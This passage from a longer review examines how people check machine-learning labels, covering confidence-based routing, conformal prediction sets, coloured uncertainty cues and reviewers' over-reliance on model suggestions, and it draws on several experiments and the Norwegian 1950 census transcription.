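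If the software accepts a share $k$ of the labels, and these have accuracy $a_k$, then

$$\text{final label accuracy} = k\,a_k + (1-k)\,r$$

where $r$ is the accuracy of the queued labels after review. Reviewer B from the first section caught 90 of 100 errors, rejected 40 of 900 correct labels, and finished with 950 correct labels out of 1,000. Suppose B now checks only the 300 labels with scores below 0.9, and has the same rates at every score. B catches about 58 of the 65 errors in the queue and rejects about 10 correct labels, so about 948 labels are right at the end.

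B does less than a third of the work and loses almost no accuracy, because checking the other 700 labels would catch about 31 more errors but add about 30 false rejections. However, error recall falls from 90% to about 58%, since B never sees 35 of the errors. A hospital looking for mislabelled tumours would not accept that drop in recall to save work.

The 2021 results allow a rough estimate of how routing would have performed in that study. The last row of this table shows the result of accepting every label with a score of 0.8 or more and using the score-only participants' answers for the rest. All three rows cover the score ranges in which people judged images.

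| | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off alone | About 85% | About 85% |
| People alone | 85% | 76% |
| Routing | About 88% | About 84% |

Routing improves on people alone in both cases, but it beats the cut-off only on ImageNet, where people recognise more of the objects. The follow-up, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, reports a similar pattern for its own participants. On ImageNet, accuracy was 88.6% with routing and 86.1% for the machine alone, but on birds it was 87.5% and 87.4%. Participants only answered yes or no, so neither study shows how often they could have corrected a label they rejected.

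### How many images should people review?

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study routing for classifiers with two possible answers. Such a classifier might give each wildlife photograph a probability $p$ that it contains an animal. The software answers "no animal" if $p$ is below a lower threshold $\tau_l$, and "animal" if it is at or above an upper threshold $\tau_u$. A person judges everything in between. The aim is to choose the thresholds that give the best results without exceeding a review budget $B$:

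$$\max_{\tau_l < \tau_u} C(\tau_l, \tau_u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(\tau_l, \tau_u) \le B$$

$H$ is the number of cases that go to a person, and $C$ is meant to be the expected number of correct decisions, but their formula for $C$ counts only the positive cases that the system finds. A system could maximise it by answering "animal" every time and sending no cases to a person. They note that $C$ can instead count all correct decisions, which suits label checking better.

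If the scores are calibrated and reviewers never make mistakes, reviewing a case with score $p$ raises the expected number of correct decisions by $\min(p, 1-p)$. This gain is largest at $p = 0.5$, so a limited budget should go to the cases closest to 0.5. A classifier with many labels needs only one threshold, on the confidence score, and reviewers should start with the lowest scores.

Returns diminish because each additional label is less likely to be wrong than the ones before it. The calibration table from the first section shows how quickly this happens:

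| Labels, in order of review | Errors among them | Labels checked per error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 with scores from 0.6 to 0.7 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 50 with scores from 0.7 to 0.8 | 15 | 3.3 |
| 200 with scores from 0.8 to 0.9 | 30 | 6.7 |
| 700 with scores from 0.9 to 1.0 | 35 | 20 |

Muric and Minton found diminishing returns in simulations of 10,000 cases with three different distributions of scores. They measured performance mostly by F1, which combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases that the system finds. With an even mix of confident positive and confident negative scores, reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 of at most about 0.93. They also applied the method to their company's record-matching software and estimated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases going to a person. This estimate is untested, because they had no correct answers for these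 records and calculated F1 from the scores, assuming the scores were calibrated.

The assumption of perfect reviewers matters too. With perfect reviewers, more review never does harm. With real ones, it lowers final label accuracy once the labels are good enough. If reviewers always replace a wrong label with the right one, the break-even accuracy $a$ of the labels satisfies

$$\frac{1-a}{a} = \frac{\text{false rejection rate}}{\text{error recall}}$$

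For reviewer B, the right-hand side is 0.044 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.049, so $a$ is about 95%. B would lower final accuracy by checking labels that are more than 95% likely to be right. Reviewers who rarely reject correct labels can usefully check more labels.

### Handwritten codes in the Norwegian census

The Norwegian Historical Data Centre used a machine learning model to read 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes from the 1950 census. *More efficient manual review of automatically transcribed tabular data* (Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues, 2023) describes how 90,000 of them were then routed to people for checking.

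The model's confidence was below the 65% threshold for 82,177 images. Another 16,156 had invalid or unfamiliar codes, such as "t4b", which a simple rule could find without a confidence score. The team used 8,333 of these 98,333 images for tests and a pilot study, and divided the rest among seven reviewers, who had a month to check about 13,000 images each.

The reviewers saw up to 60 images on a page, all with the same predicted code. They typed a new code beside any image the model had misread and left the others alone. The paper's description of the screen mentions the predicted code but no confidence score, so the scores seem to have been used only before the review began.

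| Outcome | Share of the 90,000 images |
|---|---|
| Reviewer changed the code | 62.8% |
| Reviewer agreed with the model | 31.9% |
| Reviewer was unsure or could not read the code | 5.0% |
| Reviewer entered or accepted an invalid code | 0.3% |

The reviewers changed about 56,500 codes. If 3% of the model's codes were wrong, as its reported accuracy of 97% suggests, a random sample of 90,000 would have contained about 2,700 errors. With routing, reviewers therefore had roughly 20 times as many errors to fix as they would have had in a random sample of the same size. The invalid codes account for only part of this, because even if all of them were wrong, about 55% of the low-confidence codes must have been wrong as well.

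These figures depend on the reviewers' answers being correct. To check this, the team gave 9,000 of the images to two reviewers each. The two agreed on 86.4% and disagreed on 8.9%, and at least one was unsure about the remaining 4.7%. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that one reviewer per image was enough, given how hard these images were. The agreement rate may overstate the reviewers' accuracy a little, because both saw the same predicted code and could have accepted the same mistake. This could affect only about a third of the double-checked images, because at least one reviewer did not accept the model's code on the others.

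The project wasn't an experiment, because it had no comparison group that checked a random sample or saw the scores. But it does show that selecting images with low scores can uncover a large concentration of errors in a real collection, and that people can correct most of them without necessarily seeing the scores.

### Errors above the threshold

Even good reviewers can't catch a wrong label that scores above the threshold, because it is never routed to them. In the census, nobody checked valid codes with scores of 65% or more. The number of errors left among them depends on what the reported accuracy of 97% covers. If it covers all 2.3 million codes, the model made about 69,000 errors and roughly 12,500 remained after the review. If it covers only the codes that passed the threshold, about 66,000 errors remained, more than the reviewers had fixed.

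The remaining errors may also be concentrated in a few categories. The 11 most common occupations made up 70% of the images, while 329 others shared the remaining 30%. Among the images that people reviewed, the model made more mistakes on rare codes, and it misread every image of some of them. It often confused codes that look alike, such as reading 324 as 224 or 334. The team warns that several occupations would have vanished from the records without the review. If the model also misread rare codes with high confidence, those mistakes are still in the records, and they could badly mislead a historian who studies a rare occupation, even though the collection is 97% accurate overall.

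Pedersen and colleagues suggest also checking a random 3% of the high-confidence images, which would show how many errors remain and whether the threshold is too low. For rare categories, the team would need to sample more heavily from the codes that the model tends to confuse with them.

### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and researchers have found it in airport baggage screening and radiology tasks. In signal detection terms, people raise their threshold for reporting a target, so they also make fewer false alarms.

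Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied the effect in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* by reanalysing experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and other cells. When 10% of the cells were blasts, students missed 51.1% of the blasts. Some of the shift towards answering "not a blast" was sensible, because students knew the proportion in advance and a doubtful cell is less likely to be a blast when blasts are rare. But missing a cancerous cell is usually much worse than a false alarm.

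Having more people look at each image didn't solve the problem. If each person has a chance $p$ of recognising a blast, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority of three recognises it is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

This is lower than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half. For the students' 48.9%, it is 48.4%, and a majority of seven would do slightly worse still. In the real data, misses also increased with the number of votes.

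Epping and colleagues then tested two remedies with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Participants also saw feedback images, mixed in with these, for which they learned the right answer. When 20% of the feedback images were also blasts, individuals missed around 35% to 40% of the blasts. When half were blasts, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

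The other remedy was to ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, and then correct it. The team adjusted each probability $p$ to a new value $f$ with

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

and chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to fit the images with known answers. Adjusting each person's answers separately made individuals' misses more common, at about 58%. But after the team averaged nine people's adjusted answers and adjusted the average again, only about 9% of blasts were missed, with about 3% false alarms. Simple votes by nine people missed 28%.

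The miss rates for rare cells may not apply to rare wrong labels, because the two search tasks differ. If reviewers also miss a larger share of wrong labels when these are rare, they will catch a smaller share in ordinary work than in experiments, where errors are far more common.

| Labels that people checked | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Ingram and colleagues, Bondi and colleagues | One half |
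| Nguyen and colleagues, ordinary photographs | One half |
| Harris and colleagues | One third |
| Norwegian census, all codes | About 3% |
| Norwegian census, codes sent for review | About 63% |

Routing may reduce this problem by removing most of the correct labels before a person sees them. In the calibration table, 10% of all labels are wrong, but 22% of those with confidence below 0.9 are. An organisation could also add labels that it knows are wrong and tell reviewers afterwards whether they caught them, much as DiagnosUs does with its feedback images. Either change could also make reviewers reject more correct labels, which would matter most where nearly all labels are right.

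The experiments with many wrong labels therefore resemble work on a routed queue more than checking everything a classifier produces. But the experiments by Ingram and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues included labels with both high and low confidence, whereas the low-confidence codes in the census queue all scored below 65%. Scores in such a queue could only separate doubtful labels from very doubtful ones, so they would probably be less informative to reviewers. Bondi and colleagues found that a notice helped people with photographs on which the model had deferred, but none of these experiments compared a routed queue with and without numerical scores.

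## Does the way confidence is displayed matter?

Software can show confidence as a number beside one label, as a list of candidate labels, or as colour or brightness on the picture. Ingram and colleagues tried three score formats and found little difference in how many labels people accepted. Larger format changes do seem to matter, but they help with some labels and hurt with others. In the largest image experiment on this question, people did best with one label and its score when the classifier was right, and with a longer list of labels when it was wrong.

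### Building a prediction set

A prediction set is a list of possible labels that contains the true one with a stated probability, such as 90%. The usual way to build one is split conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's probabilities into lists of varying length. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in detail.

Suppose a developer wants sets that contain the true label 90% of the time and has 19 pictures with known labels that the classifier never trained on. For each picture, the developer takes the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label and subtracts it from 1. A high result means the classifier did badly on that picture. The developer then sorts the 19 results and picks out the one at rank

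$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures and $\alpha$ is the accepted failure rate. If the 18th smallest result is 0.85, the set for any new picture includes every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85, or 15%. The first row below is the fox from the first section, and the other two are also invented.

| Picture | Fox | Dog | Wolf | Prediction set |
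|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fox from the first section | 66% | 24% | 10% | Fox, dog |
| A clear photograph | 95% | 4% | 1% | Fox |
| A blurred photograph | 40% | 35% | 25% | Fox, dog, wolf |

This works because a new picture from the same source makes 20 results in all, and its result is equally likely to fall at any rank. That result has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18, and whenever it is, the true label is in the set. The probabilities don't need to be calibrated. A poor classifier produces longer sets, but they still contain the true label 90% of the time.

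However, the 90% is an average over all pictures, so the sets could contain the true label for 98% of daytime photographs and only 70% of night-time ones. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers wrongly describe the guarantee as holding for each individual case. The guarantee also fails if the new pictures come from a different source. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs can never put "squirrel" in a set.

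A bare list also omits how probable each label is. In the first row, "fox" is almost three times as probable as "dog", but the list doesn't show this. Reviewers can still use the length of the list as a coarse confidence score.

### One label, ten labels or a set

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared these formats directly. This team is different from the one that ran the income experiment. They recruited 600 people and kept 599, about 150 for each of four displays: no advice, the classifier's first label with its score, its ten most probable labels with their scores, and a 95% prediction set with labels in order of probability but no scores.

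Each person labelled 16 ImageNet photographs, using a search tool to choose from all 1,000 categories, and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. Four photographs were clean. The experimenters had heavily corrupted the other 12 with blur, snow or frost, which made them "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the pictures the classifier had trained on.

| | Clean pictures | Corrupted pictures | All 16 pictures |
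|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 53% | 38% | 41% |
| One label with its score | 74% | 59% | 63% |
| Ten labels with scores | 76% | 59% | 64% |
| Prediction set | 73% | 63% | 66% |
| Classifier alone | 73% | 52% | About 57% |

Advice in any of the three formats raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and the formats finished within three points of one another. The experimenters had also chosen equal numbers of easy and hard pictures, so these averages hide much larger differences, as the results for corrupted pictures show. A picture counted as easy if the classifier had given the correct label a probability of at least about 49%.

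| Corrupted pictures | Classifier's first label right | No advice | One label | Ten labels | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | About 38% | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, about 30 labels in the set | 0% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, about 91 labels in the set | 10% | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

(The 38% for easy pictures is an estimate from the other averages.)

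The middle row comes closest to testing how well people find errors, since every first label in it was wrong. People who saw the wrong label with its score were right about seven points less often than people who saw neither. The gap is about 11 points in the last row, where nine of the ten first labels were wrong. Some people evidently accepted wrong labels that they would otherwise have avoided, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. Nobody saw the label without its score, so the experiment can't show whether the score made this better or worse. The figures also don't measure error recall, because someone who rejected a wrong label and then chose another wrong one still counts as wrong.

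The longer lists helped when they contained the answer. The ten-label lists included the true label for 60% of the pictures in the middle row but only 20% in the last, where people using them did far worse than people with no help. The prediction sets included it for 90% of the pictures in both rows. Even so, people with sets did only as well as unaided people in the last row, because searching 91 labels for one that fits a badly blurred picture is about as hard as thinking of the answer yourself.

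A list also seems to discourage people from looking beyond it. On clean pictures, about 95% of people with ten labels and 90% of those with sets took all their answers from the list, while only 39% of those with one label always accepted it. On corrupted pictures, the shares fell to 25% for ten labels, 48% for sets and 3% for one label. People sometimes answered wrongly even when the correct label was shown. It was on the list for 80% of the errors that people with ten labels made on clean pictures, and for 60% of the errors made by people with sets.

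The pattern was similar for clean pictures. On easy ones, people did better with one label or ten than with a set. On hard pictures with short sets (eight labels on average), accuracy was 74.2% with a set, 64.5% with ten labels and 55.6% with one, though the uncertainty ranges for a set and ten labels overlap, as do those for ten labels and one. On hard pictures with long sets (about 51 labels on average), accuracy with a set fell to 52.8%.

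### Which format wins in ordinary work?

Half of the pictures in the experiment were hard, which is unusual for a classifier worth deploying. The results for corrupted pictures can be reweighted for other mixtures. If $e$ is the share of easy pictures, and the two hard groups are equally common, one label and a prediction set give the same accuracy when

$$89.6e + 28.9(1-e) = 79.5e + 48.1(1-e)$$

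which makes $e$ about 66%. The single label wins whenever more than about two thirds of the pictures are easy.

In a set of 1,000 corrupted pictures, 900 easy and 100 hard, people shown one label would get about 835 right at these rates, and people shown sets would get about 764 right. Those shown sets would get 19 more of the hard pictures right but about 91 fewer of the easy ones. An organisation that cares mainly about final label accuracy should therefore prefer the single label, though one that cares mainly about catching wrong labels might still prefer the set.

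The software can't switch formats to suit each picture, because sorting pictures into easy and hard requires knowing the correct answer. It can count the labels in each set, though, and for clean pictures a longer set is a fairly good warning that the classifier may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues built sets for 25,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs. About 14,000 of the sets held a single label, which was right 96.1% of the time, so about 545 of these labels were wrong. The classifier was right on 82.5% of clean photographs, which implies about 4,400 errors overall.

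Only about one error in eight would therefore have reached a reviewer as a single label. The skimming reviewer from the second section, who catches 95% of flagged errors and 60% of the rest, would catch about 91% of all errors by treating every set with more than one label as a flag. But they would have to look closely at 44% of the pictures. Flagging the 44% with the lowest ordinary confidence scores would probably work about as well, because the sets come from the same probabilities.

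The exact figures for corrupted pictures should be read with caution, because the experiment gave people better sets than such pictures would usually produce. The sets contained the true label for 95% of the corrupted pictures in the experiment, but for only about 80% of all the pictures the researchers had corrupted in those five ways. The figure for hard pictures must be lower still, since easy pictures almost always have the true label in the set.

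The choice of photographs also affects the results. Each hard row is based on ten photographs, and unaided people did more than twice as well on one group of ten as on the other. Oddly, they did better on the group with the longer sets, which was harder for the classifier. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between people but not between photographs, so the published ranges, mostly about plus or minus five points, are too narrow for predicting results on new photographs.

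The amount people would pay for advice in each format doesn't show which format works best. For the same advice on another 16 pictures, they offered an average of $1.70 for one label, $1.84 for ten and $1.78 for a set. In every case, the advice had raised their earnings by less than a dollar.

### Does it help if the list changes length?

The prediction sets in that experiment varied in length and had no scores, unlike the ten-label lists. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets with fixed-length lists and left scores out of both. Participants saw either no advice, the classifier's three most probable labels, or a prediction set. Both kinds of list came with the same stated chance of containing the answer, about 94%.

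The image task used ObjectNet, a collection of photos of household objects taken from awkward angles. Three groups of 50 people each sorted 100 pictures into 20 categories. Each picture appeared for 0.22 seconds to make the task harder. People saw the correct answer after each response.

People with prediction sets were more accurate than people with three labels, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.01). If individual accuracies follow a bell curve, the average person with a set did better than about 69% of the people with three labels. People with sets were also more accurate than people with no advice, by 0.8 standard deviations, while people with three labels were not statistically significantly more accurate than people with no advice. People also did better with sets than with three labels in tests using Reddit comments and names in Wikipedia sentences. Response times on the image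 task did not differ significantly.

The prediction sets were much shorter than the fixed lists, averaging 1.68 labels, and they helped most when they contained only one label. This explains much of the difference from the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose classifier chose among 1,000 categories and sometimes produced sets of 90 labels. With 20 categories, a prediction set usually has one or two labels. When the classifier is confident, the reviewer doesn't have to consider two more labels, and otherwise the set offers an alternative.

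In one of the text tasks, the researchers deliberately lengthened the sets from an average of 2.49 labels to 2.77. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. This is consistent with longer sets lowering accuracy, but the drop is small enough to be due to chance.

A set is also least helpful for finding mistakes when it contains only one label. If that label is wrong, the reviewer sees a confident answer and no alternatives, just as with an error scored at 98% confidence. This problem may have affected the ObjectNet results. The classifier was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and mobile phones, and people shown its sets tended to do worse on those objects than people working alone.

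The experiment shows that a list of varying length is better than a list of three. It doesn't show whether a varying list is also better than a single label with a score, such as "fox, 66%", because no participant saw one.

### A second test, with photographs of people

An overlapping team followed this up with new pictures and new participants in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked 200 people to identify the occupations of people in photographs, again from 20 options. Each photograph was visible for one second. Some participants had no advice, and the others saw one of three kinds of prediction set with a target coverage of 90%.

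The odds of a correct answer were higher with ordinary conformal sets than without advice for every age group in the photographs, but the size of the increase varied widely between groups.

| Apparent age of the person in the photograph | Change in odds, ordinary sets | Change in odds, sets adjusted to give each age group 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 34% higher | 37% higher |
| Middle | 20% higher | 19% higher |
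| Older | 8% higher | 9% lower |
| Unknown | 6% higher | 9% lower |

If someone is right 70% of the time without advice, raising their odds of a correct answer by 20% would make them right about 74% of the time. Among the ordinary sets, only the gain for middle-aged people was significant at the usual 5% level. This modestly supports the first experiment, but it isn't an independent replication because several of the same researchers ran it.

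The classifier was worst at recognising the occupations of older people, so ordinary sets contained the true label less often for them. The usual remedy is to build the sets separately for each group so that every group's sets contain the true label 90% of the time. This made the sets longer for the groups the classifier found difficult, and people seemed to do worse with these sets than with no advice, though the two losses could be due to chance. Across all the tasks in the paper, differences in how much the sets helped were associated with differences in their length, and showed no clear relation to how often they contained the true label.

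A designer could easily make the same mistake with label checking. Most of the errors a reviewer needs to find are in hard pictures, and a higher guarantee makes the lists for those pictures longer.

### Colour on the picture

Colour can mark individual objects instead of a whole photograph. In Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, 120 people each worked on 15 street scenes, correcting boxes that an object detector had drawn around cars, pedestrians and other objects. An object detector is a program that locates and labels objects. Half of the people saw ordinary boxes, and the other half saw boxes with borders coloured on a scale from blue, for high confidence in the box's position, to red, for low confidence.

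The usual measure of a box's quality is the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover together. A perfect box scores 100%.

| | Average box quality | Seconds per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 86.9% | |
| People with ordinary boxes | 88.28% | 26.7 |
| People with coloured boxes | 88.98% | 24.8 |

People who saw the colours produced better boxes and worked about 7% faster. The gain in quality, from 88.28% to 88.98%, is tiny in absolute terms. For a box that is the right size but too far to one side, it means being off by about 5.8% of the box's width instead of 6.2%, a difference of less than half a pixel on a car 100 pixels wide. But the gain is substantial relative to how much people improved the detector's boxes, which was about 1.4 points without colours and 2.1 with them.

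The experiment's clearest result is that people with coloured boxes were more likely to change the uncertain ones, while people with ordinary boxes were more likely to change the certain ones. The researchers checked whether participants had changed each of about 10,600 boxes. Among people with ordinary boxes, the odds of a change fell by about 36% for each step up a logarithmic scale of uncertainty, and these people spent much of their time adjusting boxes that already fitted well. Among people with coloured boxes, the odds rose by about 33% per step.

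This is the shift of attention described in the second section, and it carries the same risk. If the detector is wrongly sure of a box, a blue border makes people less likely to correct it. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues note this risk and suggest that software should occasionally ask people to check blue boxes too. The instructions also contributed to the shift. They told people to pay particular attention to uncertain boxes while still checking all of them, and only the group with colours could see which boxes were uncertain.

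The evidence for gains in quality and speed is weaker than the evidence for the shift in effort. The main tests were one-tailed, so they could detect only an improvement (p = 0.015 for quality and p = 0.045 for speed). In a two-tailed analysis that accounted for repeated measurements of each person, the gain in quality remained significant (p = 0.030), but the gain in speed did not (p = 0.086).

The gain in quality fell further, from 0.70 to 0.40 points, when the researchers adjusted for the initial quality of the detector's boxes, and it was no longer significant (p = 0.136). They attributed this to the easy scenes, where the boxes need little correction and colours can't add much. But such an adjustment lowers the estimate only if the two groups started with boxes of different quality. Each person saw a random selection of scenes, and those with colours must have happened to get somewhat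 better boxes, which would account for about two fifths of the apparent gain.

On medium and difficult scenes alone, the adjusted gain was still 0.55 points (p = 0.040). Quality improved most clearly on medium scenes, and reviewers saved the most time on difficult ones, at 2.8 seconds. Neither effect was significant on easy scenes.

The colours showed how sure the detector was about a box's position, and participants could not change the labels "car" or "cyclist", so the experiment did not measure how many wrong labels people would find. The colours may also have helped more here than they would in label checking, because a box that is slightly too wide is easy to overlook unless something draws attention to it, while a cyclist labelled as a tram is obvious at a glance. The experiment is still good evidence that people use the colours to decide where to direct their effort.

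### Graded cues and all-or-nothing cues

A red-to-blue scale is a graded cue, meaning it shows many levels of confidence. The borders in the Air Force experiments were either green or yellow, and the colour changed between 79% and 80% confidence. A graded cue gives reviewers more information, so it ought to help them more.

*Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) tested this idea in visual search, where people look for a target in a large image, such as a satellite photograph. The traditional way to help them is to draw a box around any region that a classifier flags as possibly containing a target. Kneusel and Mozer note that experts usually reject such boxes. Their alternative, soft highlighting, makes regions stand out to varying degrees. Across their experiments, people consistently searched better with soft highlighting than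 with boxes.

Graded cues may help more when people search an image than when they check one label for a whole photograph, because label checking leaves no other regions to neglect. When a box marks one region in a search, everything outside it looks equally safe, including a region that only just missed the cut-off. Soft highlighting can faintly emphasize that region and leave the rest of the picture in view. A strong cue can also hold people's attention when it is wrong. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) studied this problem with search cues in an augmented-reality headset in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*.

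In simpler decisions, the extra detail seems to add little. In the Flinders University thesis discussed earlier, people did about as well with a two-way aid as with a graded one. However, they used both so imperfectly that they could have missed any advantage the graded one offered.

Showing score ranges instead of a single flag may also add little information. For the classifier in the first section's calibration table, the four score ranges separate correct from wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.718, where 0.5 is chance. Flagging every label below 0.9 merges the four ranges into two and gives an AUROC of 0.694, which loses only about 11% of the improvement over chance. The flag would lose more information with a classifier whose low scores were more spread out.

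Unlike a fixed colour, a number lets reviewers use their own cut-off. A hospital that wants to catch more errors can tell its staff to look closely at every image with confidence below 95%. With green and yellow borders, it would have to ask the developer to change the cut-off.

### What applies to wrong labels

When the classifier's first label is wrong, showing alternatives helps people find the right one, as long as the list includes it and is short enough to read. This is the best-supported effect of display format on wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues observed it, and the ObjectNet results fit the point about length. There is also good evidence that, on easy images, a long list makes people less likely to choose a first label that is correct.

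However, both experiments asked people to label pictures, and the results could differ when reviewers only accept or reject a label. A reviewer doesn't need to see "jackal" as an alternative to notice that "fox" is wrong. Alternatives may mainly help reviewers choose the correct replacement, which would raise final label accuracy without raising error recall. To separate these two effects, an experiment would need to have people reject labels first and replace them afterwards.

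The evidence that graded highlighting helps comes from visual search, and the evidence that a colour scale redirects effort comes from correcting bounding boxes. A red border would probably attract a second look in label checking too, as participants in the Air Force experiments said yellow borders did. Whether those second looks catch more wrong labels than the blue and green borders lead reviewers to miss depends on the classifier's high-confidence errors, which the choice of colours doesn't affect.

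An untested design could combine the two formats. The software would show a single label with its score, and list alternatives only if the reviewer rejects that label. The alternatives would then not draw reviewers away from a correct label while they are judging it, but would still help them find a replacement for one they reject.

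## Do reviewers accept wrong labels because they see the model's answer, and do experts resist?

A reviewer who sees "fox, 95%" under a picture of a jackal has two reasons to accept the mistake. The label suggests an answer, and the high score makes that answer seem reliable. Many experiments show reviewers the label and score together, so it is easy to attribute errors to the score when the label caused them.

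To separate the effect of the model's label from the effect of its confidence score, an experiment needs three groups working on the same misclassified images. Suppose 20% of people who label a jackal from scratch call it a fox, 35% accept "fox" when they see the model's label, and 38% accept it when they also see the score. The label has then caused 15 percentage points of over-reliance and the score another 3. Few experiments include all three groups. The evidence so far suggests that the label has a much larger effect than the score, and that specialists resist it better than novices but still accept some wrong labels.

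### Suggestions pull people's labels towards the model's

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how people label text when they see suggested labels without confidence scores. People recruited online read 200 quotes from community conversations about health and vaccines in New York, and chose which of 20 themes applied to each. Some saw no suggestions. The others saw themes picked by GPT-4, a language model, as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the form. The whole study had 350 participants according to the published abstract, but 410 according to a longer version of the paper.

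Five people labelled each quote, and the researchers kept the themes that at least three of them chose. Without suggestions, these majority labels had a 40% overlap with GPT-4's. With suggestions, the overlap was between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. People who worked without suggestions applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, while people who saw plain-text suggestions applied it to 19.

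The suggestions didn't save time. People spent an average of 54 seconds on each quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though the difference may be due to the time spent rating how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions reported feeling more confident in their answers.

Themes like these have no agreed right answer, so the experiment shows that suggestions influence people but not that they cause errors. A clear photograph of a fox leaves less room for influence. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against the labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 when they graded the same answers against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. An organisation that measures its image classifier against labels that reviewers have checked could overestimate its accuracy in the same way, so it needs some labels from people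 who haven't seen the classifier's answers.

The ImageNet experiment by Zhang and colleagues gave more direct evidence of harm, but nobody in it saw a wrong label without its score.

### A better model's mistakes may be harder to reject

A text-labelling experiment by Desmond and colleagues suggests that people won't necessarily accept fewer errors from a better model, even though it makes fewer. They gave one group of participants no help, another a weak model trained on 21 labelled messages, and a third a stronger model trained on 221.

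| | No help | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Model's first label right | | 44% | 59% |
| Right label among the first five | | 86% | 94% |
| Participants' accuracy | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Seconds per message | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Wrong first labels that participants accepted | | 11% | 26% |

Both models helped by about the same amount, although only the gain with the weak model was statistically significant. The time savings of 3% to 6% depended on people finding the right label among the five the software showed first. When they had to open the full list, they took about twice as long, probably because the software sorted it by probability instead of alphabetically.

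The last row is surprising. Each participant labelled 79 messages. The weak model got about 44 of them wrong and the strong model about 32, and participants accepted about five of the weak model's errors and almost nine of the strong model's. If the published spreads are standard deviations across participants, the gap between 11% and 26% is about five times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

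Desmond and colleagues suggest that the scores played a part. The weak model tended to give its first label a high probability whether it was right or wrong, and its confident mistakes may have made people wary. The strong model gave lower probabilities and was right more often, so people may have trusted it when they shouldn't have.

A simpler explanation is that the additional training probably fixed the easy mistakes first, leaving the strong model with errors on messages that confuse people too. The paper doesn't report how often people without help chose the same wrong labels, so participants may have made some of the 26% anyway. The two models differed in both labels and scores, and both assisted groups always saw the labels and scores together, so the experiment can't show whether the labels or the scores mattered.

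If the simpler explanation is right, reviewers would also miss a larger share of a better image classifier's errors.

### What the score adds to the label

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) came closest to the three-group comparison, but it used sentences instead of images. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked people recruited online whether sentences written by Gemini, the company's chatbot, were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

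The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted answers. Its confidence score was the share of the remaining answers that agreed with the majority verdict, not a softmax probability. These scores were fairly well calibrated.

Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the assistant's output or none of it. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences with scores of 62% or lower, on which the verdict was right 60.5% of the time. The researchers chose these sentences because people working alone did better on them than the AI did.

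Two pairs of groups differed only in whether they saw the score. In the first pair, both groups saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict, and one also saw the score, shown in a form such as "low (65%)". Figures marked "about" are estimates based on the paper's regression results.

| What people saw | People right when the verdict was right | People right when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
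| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 43% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and score | 84% | About 46% |

When the AI misjudged a sentence, seeing its reasoning and verdict lowered people's accuracy by about 18 points if the confidence score was hidden and about 15 points if it was shown.

In the second pair of groups, one saw only the verdict and the other saw the verdict with its score. Seeing both lowered accuracy on the AI's errors by about 9 points, which was statistically significant (p = 0.042). Seeing the verdict alone lowered it by somewhere between 4 and 8 points, which was not significant. Jain and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on a verdict when it comes with reasoning or a score.

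This conclusion is weak for the confidence score. One result just passed the test for significance and a similar one fell short, so the difference between them may be due to chance, and the paper doesn't report a direct test of that difference. The score's estimated effect was no more than about 5 points in the second pair, and it went the other way in the first. The abstract lists confidence among the things that led to over-reliance, but people over-relied just as much on the full output without the score.

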